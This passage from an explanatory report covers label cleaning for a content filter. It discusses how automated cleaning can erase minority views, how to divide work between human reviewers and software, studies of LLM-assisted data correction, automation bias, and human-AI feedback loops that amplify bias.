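Minority views are harder to protect, because they often concern common items. Suppose the company cleans individual labels on jokes about religion. Devout annotators supplied 100 of these labels and called the joke harmful in 60. Other annotators supplied 400 and also called it harmful in 60. Overall, 24% of the labels are "harmful", so a classifier that doesn't know who gave each label will put the probability of "acceptable" at about 0.76 for a typical joke. This is just above the 0.75 threshold from the earlier example, and confident learning will flag every "harmful" label:

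| | Devout annotators | Other annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Labels before cleaning | 100 | 400 |
| "Harmful" labels before cleaning | 60 | 60 |
| Labels removed | 60 (60%) | 60 (15%) |
| "Harmful" labels after cleaning | 0 | 0 |

The cleaned data will look perfectly consistent, and the view of most devout annotators will have disappeared.

Many labels like these are probably sincere. In *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024), an expert examined minority labels in two datasets, including one on sexism, and found that most were valid opinions rather than noise. For example, a post describing women as delicate and deserving of tender care could seem either kind or sexist. *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024), which draws on interviews with dataset creators, warns that filtering can perpetuate dominant cultural beliefs.

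Researchers have used the same signal for opposite purposes. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025) treats minority preferences about AI-generated images as harmful to training and reduces their effect. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains reward models for particular cultural groups and keeps only the pairs on which a general reward model disagrees with the group's choice. This leaves between a third and a half of the data. A low probability shows that a label is unusual, but the developer still has to find out why.

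Annotators' explanations can help distinguish labelling errors from valid disagreement. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences, explained every label and then judged whether each explanation made sense. A label counted as an error only if its explanation didn't hold up. Of the automatic methods tested, GPT-4 was the best at telling errors from valid disagreement, but it did worse than people. Newer models may do better.

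The company can look for views that cleaning has removed by recording who gave each label and what the reply was about, then comparing removal rates. In the example, cleaning removed 120 of the 500 labels on religious jokes, or 24%. This overall rate doesn't show that cleaning removed 60% of the labels from devout annotators and 15% of those from the others. A gap doesn't prove that the cleaning was wrong, because one group may have misunderstood the rule or had less training. Retesting the annotators and asking for their reasons can help tell these cases apart.

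The company should also train one filter on the original data and another on the cleaned data, and compare their errors for each group and type of reply. The test set must not have gone through the same cleaning, or it will lack the same views. It also needs enough carefully checked examples from small groups, since *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) found that wrong labels in the training or test data can distort measured differences between groups. If the filter trained on cleaned data does worse for one group, the company can restore that group's labels, provided it kept a copy of everything it removed.

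## Dividing the work between human reviewers and automated cleaning

Software can cheaply check every label in a dataset. Asking annotators what they meant requires a human reviewer, who can do this for only a small share of the labels. The best division of work depends on which errors the company expects to find.

### Which errors each one finds

| Type of error | Human reviewers | Automated cleaning |
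|---|---|---|
| Random slips | Good at correcting a slip once they see it, but reading every label costs too much, and tired reviewers make slips of their own | Good, because a slip breaks the pattern in the other labels |
| Factual errors | Good if they know the subject or have time to look it up | Good on well-known facts, but a model may replace an unusual truth with a familiar falsehood |
| Misread rules | Good, because they can ask annotators to explain the rule | Good if a few annotators misread the rule, but poor if most did, because the misreading is then the normal pattern |
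| Ambiguous items | Fair, because each reader often notices only one meaning, so it takes several readers | Fair at finding replies with a probability near 50%, but unable to learn what the writer meant |
| Minority views | Fair, because they can ask for reasons and run retests, but reviewers from the majority may overrule a view they don't share | Poor, because a rare opinion looks like a mistake |
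| Social bias shared by people and model | Poor unless they compare counterfactual pairs or come from outside the group | Poor, because biased labels fit the pattern and correct ones may stand out as errors |

Shared social bias is the hardest case because human reviewers and automated cleaning can fail together. If both treat slang as a sign of harm, the reviewers will approve the software's mistakes, and their agreement will make those mistakes seem correct.

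### Correcting two logic datasets

Dividing the work can save a lot of effort when a rule determines the right answer. FOLIO and MALLS are datasets for testing how well models translate English into first-order logic, a formal language that lets a computer check whether a conclusion follows from its premises. For *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) had two reviewers trained in logic examine 275 translations from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS. Each reviewer checked half and then went over the other's half.

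The reviewers found mistakes in 42.5% of the FOLIO translations and 42% of those from MALLS. Some formulas had mismatched brackets, but most were valid logic that didn't match the meaning of the English. GPT-4 had written the MALLS translations, and the dataset's creators had described the test set as checked by people. The FOLIO figure is partly due to how the reviewers counted, because 73 of the 275 items were stories of about six sentences, and they counted a whole story as wrong if it had one bad sentence. If each sentence had an 80% chance of being right, a six-sentence story would be entirely right only 26% of the time.

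The reviewers also judged 17.8% of the FOLIO items and 51% of the MALLS items ambiguous, meaning that more than one translation was defensible. After they corrected both datasets, the measured accuracy of three language models rose by 11 to 23 percentage points, because correct answers had often been marked wrong.

Brunello and colleagues then tested whether a model could have found the mistakes. The model read each sentence and its formula and answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to whether the formula was right. If it answered "no" or "uncertain", it also wrote a replacement. People would review the uncertain cases first, then the rejected formulas, then the accepted ones. With Google's Gemma 4, the FOLIO translations reached 90% accuracy after people had reviewed about 20% of them, and the MALLS translations after about 5%. People checking the original translations in random order would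 have had to review 76% of either set to reach the same accuracy.

Better targeting explains only part of this saving. Reviewing 5% of MALLS can raise its accuracy by 5 points at most, so about 85% of the translations must have been right before anyone reviewed them, compared with 58% in the original dataset. The model's own replacements therefore produced most of the improvement in accuracy. On FOLIO, they must have raised accuracy from 57.5% to at least 70%.

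The 20% and 5% figures are also optimistic because the researchers simulated the human review. They assumed a perfect annotator who corrected every mistake on sight, but their own two reviewers at first disagreed about the correctness of 9.1% of the FOLIO items and 7% of the MALLS items.

More than 97% of the translations the model accepted were right. The accepted translations made up about half of each dataset, so a developer could keep only these, but would probably lose many of the hardest examples. On a third dataset, where all the formulas were already correct, the method introduced errors into no more than 5% of them. Brunello and colleagues advise testing any new model or dataset on a small sample first, because the method works only if the model rarely rejects correct formulas.

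### When a model adds little

A language model may be no better at cleaning data than a much simpler program. Shrestha (2026), in *When Do LLMs Actually Help With Data Quality?*, compared GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with simple rules on two tasks. The first was to decide whether listings from two shops described the same product. A rule that counted shared words had an F1 score of 0.950, and the model scored 0.948. The second was to find products listed under the wrong manufacturer. A rule that looked for the manufacturer's name in the product title scored 0.721, while the model scored 0.833 because it could, for example, link "SYMC" to Symantec. Shrestha created these errors by swapping manufacturers at random, which often gave implausible results, so real errors may be harder to find.

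Shrestha also tried to improve the model's instructions for matching products. On a trial set, the new instructions corrected 28 of 67 earlier mistakes and spoiled only 1 of 50 correct answers. But on all 2,194 pairs, the F1 score fell from 0.948 to 0.914. The trial had given reason to expect this, because the model had originally been right on about 2,086 pairs, and spoiling 1 in 50 of those would create about 42 new mistakes, more than the 28 corrected in the trial. A company that changes its cleaning software should therefore test it on a random sample of labels, most of which will be correct.

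Asking the same model again is unlikely to expose its mistakes. When asked five times, it gave the same answer each time for 99% of 200 sampled pairs, and taking the majority answer raised the F1 score by only 0.005.

A model can also do well on familiar data by relying on what it already knows. In the tests on film tables described earlier, Yang and colleagues asked language models to repair cells that gave a range of years instead of a film's release year. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 91% of the years right for real films. When the researchers replaced the names in the table with invented ones but kept the year ranges, its accuracy fell to 18%. The ranges were still useful evidence, since choosing the middle year would have been right for 167 of 190 films.

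The researchers found no sign that the models had memorised rows of the test tables, so the high score probably came from general knowledge about films. The company's replies will mostly concern people and events that no model has read about, so a cleaning model's score on a famous public dataset is weak evidence that it will work on those replies.

### Judgements with no answer key

Some labels depend on expert judgement that nobody can check against a rule or a fact. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could make such judgements about AI safety research proposals. Ten researchers scored 135 model-written proposals, with four people judging each one. They worked alone first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the better proposal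 at least two points higher on a five-point scale.

Researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Almost all the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which did very well on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points.

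Baig and colleagues found two reasons for the models' poor results. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on pairs of proposals that answered the same question, but there were only 18 of these pairs.

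The experts also needed help. Before discussion, they agreed with one another 53% of the time, barely more than chance. After discussion, they agreed on 68% of the judgements they were strongly confident in, but only 49% of all judgements, so discussion seems to have helped mainly when people ended up sure of their view. Some had misread a proposal the first time, while others disagreed about whether a technique would work.

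The test measures agreement with researchers, and nobody knows which proposals would have led to better research. A commenter on the forum LessWrong also doubted that either the experts or the model in *TASTE* had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The experts had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion, and the model wrote little and couldn't search the web.

Models do much better when experiments can show who was right. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models and 24 human experts designed a series of experiments on eight AI research problems, and a separate coding program ran them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best expert attempts with less than half the computing time. The tests used different tasks and models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the company should trust software more with labels that can be checked. When a label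 records an opinion, such as whether a reply is tactful, a model's objection is little reason to change it.

### Spending 1,000 reviews

Suppose the company now has 10,000 labels, of which 800 are wrong, and can pay people to review 1,000. If it picks them at random, about 8% will be wrong, so the reviewers will find about 80 mistakes and leave about 720. If software flags 1,000 labels for review instead, and half of the flags are right, the reviewers will find 500 and leave 300.

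The result can be very different if the software shares the annotators' bias. In this invented case, 700 of the 800 wrong labels are "harmful" labels on harmless replies in slang, and the other 100 are slips:

| How the company picks 1,000 labels | Slips found | Slang errors found | Wrong labels left |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10 | 70 | 720 |
| Software that doesn't share the bias | 80 | 420 | 300 |
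| Software that shares the bias | 60 | 20 | 720 |

The biased software and random review each find 80 mistakes, but the software's results are misleading. Three-quarters of the mistakes it finds are slips, so the company might conclude that its annotators are careless. In the random sample, seven-eighths of the mistakes involve slang, so the company could rewrite its rule and have people relabel all the replies in slang.

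These figures hold only if the reviewers recognise every mistake they see. Reviewers who share the annotators' bias would miss the slang errors no matter how the company picked labels for review, so the company should include reviewers who speak the dialect.

The company can't tell from the flags alone which kind of software it has. They show how many alarms were false, but not how many mistakes the software missed. To estimate that number, people have to check a random sample of the labels that the software passed.

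Suppose the company uses 800 reviews to check flagged labels and 200 to check a sample of unflagged ones. If the software doesn't share the bias, 300 of the 9,000 unflagged labels (3.3%) are wrong. The sample should then contain about 7 wrong labels, which would suggest a total of between about 150 and 630 among the unflagged labels. If the software shares the bias, 8% of the unflagged labels are wrong. The sample should then contain about 16, which would suggest a total of between about 450 and 1,130. Even a sample with no wrong labels would be consistent with a total of up to about 135.

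If the software is good, the reviewers would find about 407 mistakes with this check instead of 500, because 200 flags would go unreviewed. But without the check, the company would have no evidence that the software was good.

### How machine help can spoil human review

Software often fills in an answer for reviewers to approve or change. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* found that people's labels tend to shift towards the suggested answer.

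Suppose the software suggests a replacement for each of the 1,000 labels it flagged, and the reviewers accept every good replacement and 20% of the bad ones. If half of the flags are right, the reviewers correct 500 labels and replace 100 correct labels with wrong ones. With the software that shares the annotators' bias, only 80 flags are right, so the reviewers correct 80 labels and spoil 184. The dataset then has 104 more wrong labels than it started with, even though a person approved every change.

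People can also miss bias in such suggestions. In the hiring experiment mentioned earlier, *Michael is better than Mehmet*, participants chose applicants for two jobs using editable scores that seemed to come from an algorithm. Some participants saw scores biased against certain applicants, and others saw unbiased scores. About 60% of those who saw biased scores missed the bias even when the researchers asked about it, but the biased-score group as a whole changed more scores than the other group did. Some participants may have corrected individual scores that looked wrong without seeing the pattern.

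People who changed more scores were more likely to notice the bias, while those with more negative attitudes towards the applicants' group were less likely to. The paper also cites an earlier study by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in which people were more likely to follow an algorithm's negative advice when it concerned a member of a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Reviewers may therefore be least likely to correct the software when its bias matches their own.

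### How people absorb an algorithm's bias

One safeguard is to have reviewers answer before they see the software's suggestion. The suggestion then can't influence that answer, but it may still influence later ones. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot tested this in a three-stage experiment, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*.

Fifty people each saw 100 groups of 12 faces, for half a second per group, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image classifier on these 5,000 answers, and it chose "more sad" for 65% of new groups.

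Finally, new participants judged groups of faces, saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. When the classifier disagreed with them, they changed their answer 33% of the time. In a separate test without a partner, people changed their answers 4% of the time.

The participants' first answers, which they gave before seeing the classifier's, also changed. They chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the classifier and 56.3% on average while working with it, reaching 61.4% in the last block. A 3-point bias in the original answers had led, through the classifier, to a bias of about 11 points in other people. When people saw other people's answers instead of a classifier's, their bias did not grow.

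The classifier exaggerated the bias because the original answers were noisy as well as biased, with people right only 63% of the time. When the researchers trained a classifier on accurate answers and changed enough of them to create a 3-point bias, its bias was also 3 points. When they used random answers with the same bias, the classifier learned to predict "more sad" every time. When the data offers little else to learn from, a classifier makes the fewest errors by always predicting the more common answer.

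Reducing noise before training may therefore limit how much a filter exaggerates its annotators' bias, but it does not remove that bias. The effect may be larger or smaller for text, because annotators have much longer than half a second to read a reply.

The company should keep some reviewers who never see the software's answers and compare their labels over time with those of reviewers who do. It can also plant suggestions it knows are wrong. If reviewers accept 10 out of 50 planted suggestions, they probably accept between about 11% and 33% of bad suggestions, which is enough to show that the review needs changing.

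### An order of work

*DALL* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which users write simple rules that label a whole set of texts. People then review the texts on which the system's model is least confident or the rules disagree most, and a language model suggests corrections and better rules. In tests against three alternatives, the system was at least as accurate and took substantially less time. But people may never see mistakes in texts where the model is confident and the rules agree.

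The company can avoid this by starting with a random sample:

1. Save a copy of every original label. Set aside a random test set, and have several people from different backgrounds label it without seeing the old labels or any suggestions. Never clean this set automatically.
2. Have people review another random sample. If they find that annotators misread the rule, rewrite it and relabel the replies it affects before running any software, which would otherwise learn the misreading.
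3. Test for shared bias with counterfactual pairs. Where a test reveals one, have people relabel that type of reply instead of waiting for the software to flag it.
4. Run the software on the remaining labels. Try a simple rule as well as a model, and compare how often each one flags different groups of annotators and types of reply.
5. Give reviewers a shuffled mixture of flagged and unflagged labels without saying which are which. Hide the recorded label and the software's suggestion until they have answered.
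6. Correct slips and factual errors. For ambiguous replies and possible minority views, ask the annotators for their reasons and run retests before changing anything, and keep both answers if both hold up.
7. Compare filters trained on the original and the cleaned labels, using the untouched test set.

If the unflagged labels in step 5 contain many mistakes, the company should look for a pattern in the mistakes and return to step 2, because the same software would probably miss them again.

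### What an outside reviewer should ask for

Published datasets often come with too little information for others to check this work. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025), in *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, examined the documentation that leading AI conferences request. They found that recent papers report annotators' backgrounds and perspectives sparsely and inconsistently. Many checklists also accept a "yes" or "no" answer, which makes it hard to tell whether people labelled the data alone or with help from a language model.

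An outside reviewer of the company's filter should ask for these records:

| Record | What it lets the reviewer check |
|---|---|
| Original labels, with a code for each annotator, the date and the version of the rule | Whether cleaning changed or removed one group's answers more than another's |
| The source of each label: a person alone, a person who saw a suggestion, or a model | Whether "human" labels are independent of the software |
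| How the company recruited, trained, paid and tested annotators, and their relevant backgrounds | Whose judgement the labels represent |
| Each flag and suggestion, with the human reviewer's answers before and after seeing it | How often people gave way to the software, including on planted mistakes |
| The cleaning software's version, instructions and thresholds | Whether running it again gives the same flags |
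| Results from random samples, including unflagged labels and the sample sizes | How many mistakes may remain |
| The filter's errors before and after cleaning, for each group and type of reply | Whether cleaning helped some people at the expense of others |

Winata and colleagues propose using language models to score such documentation automatically, which could help reviewers find gaps in it. But complete documentation can still be inaccurate, so the outside reviewer should pick perhaps 100 changed or deleted labels at random and trace each one to the original answer, the reason for the change and the person who approved it.
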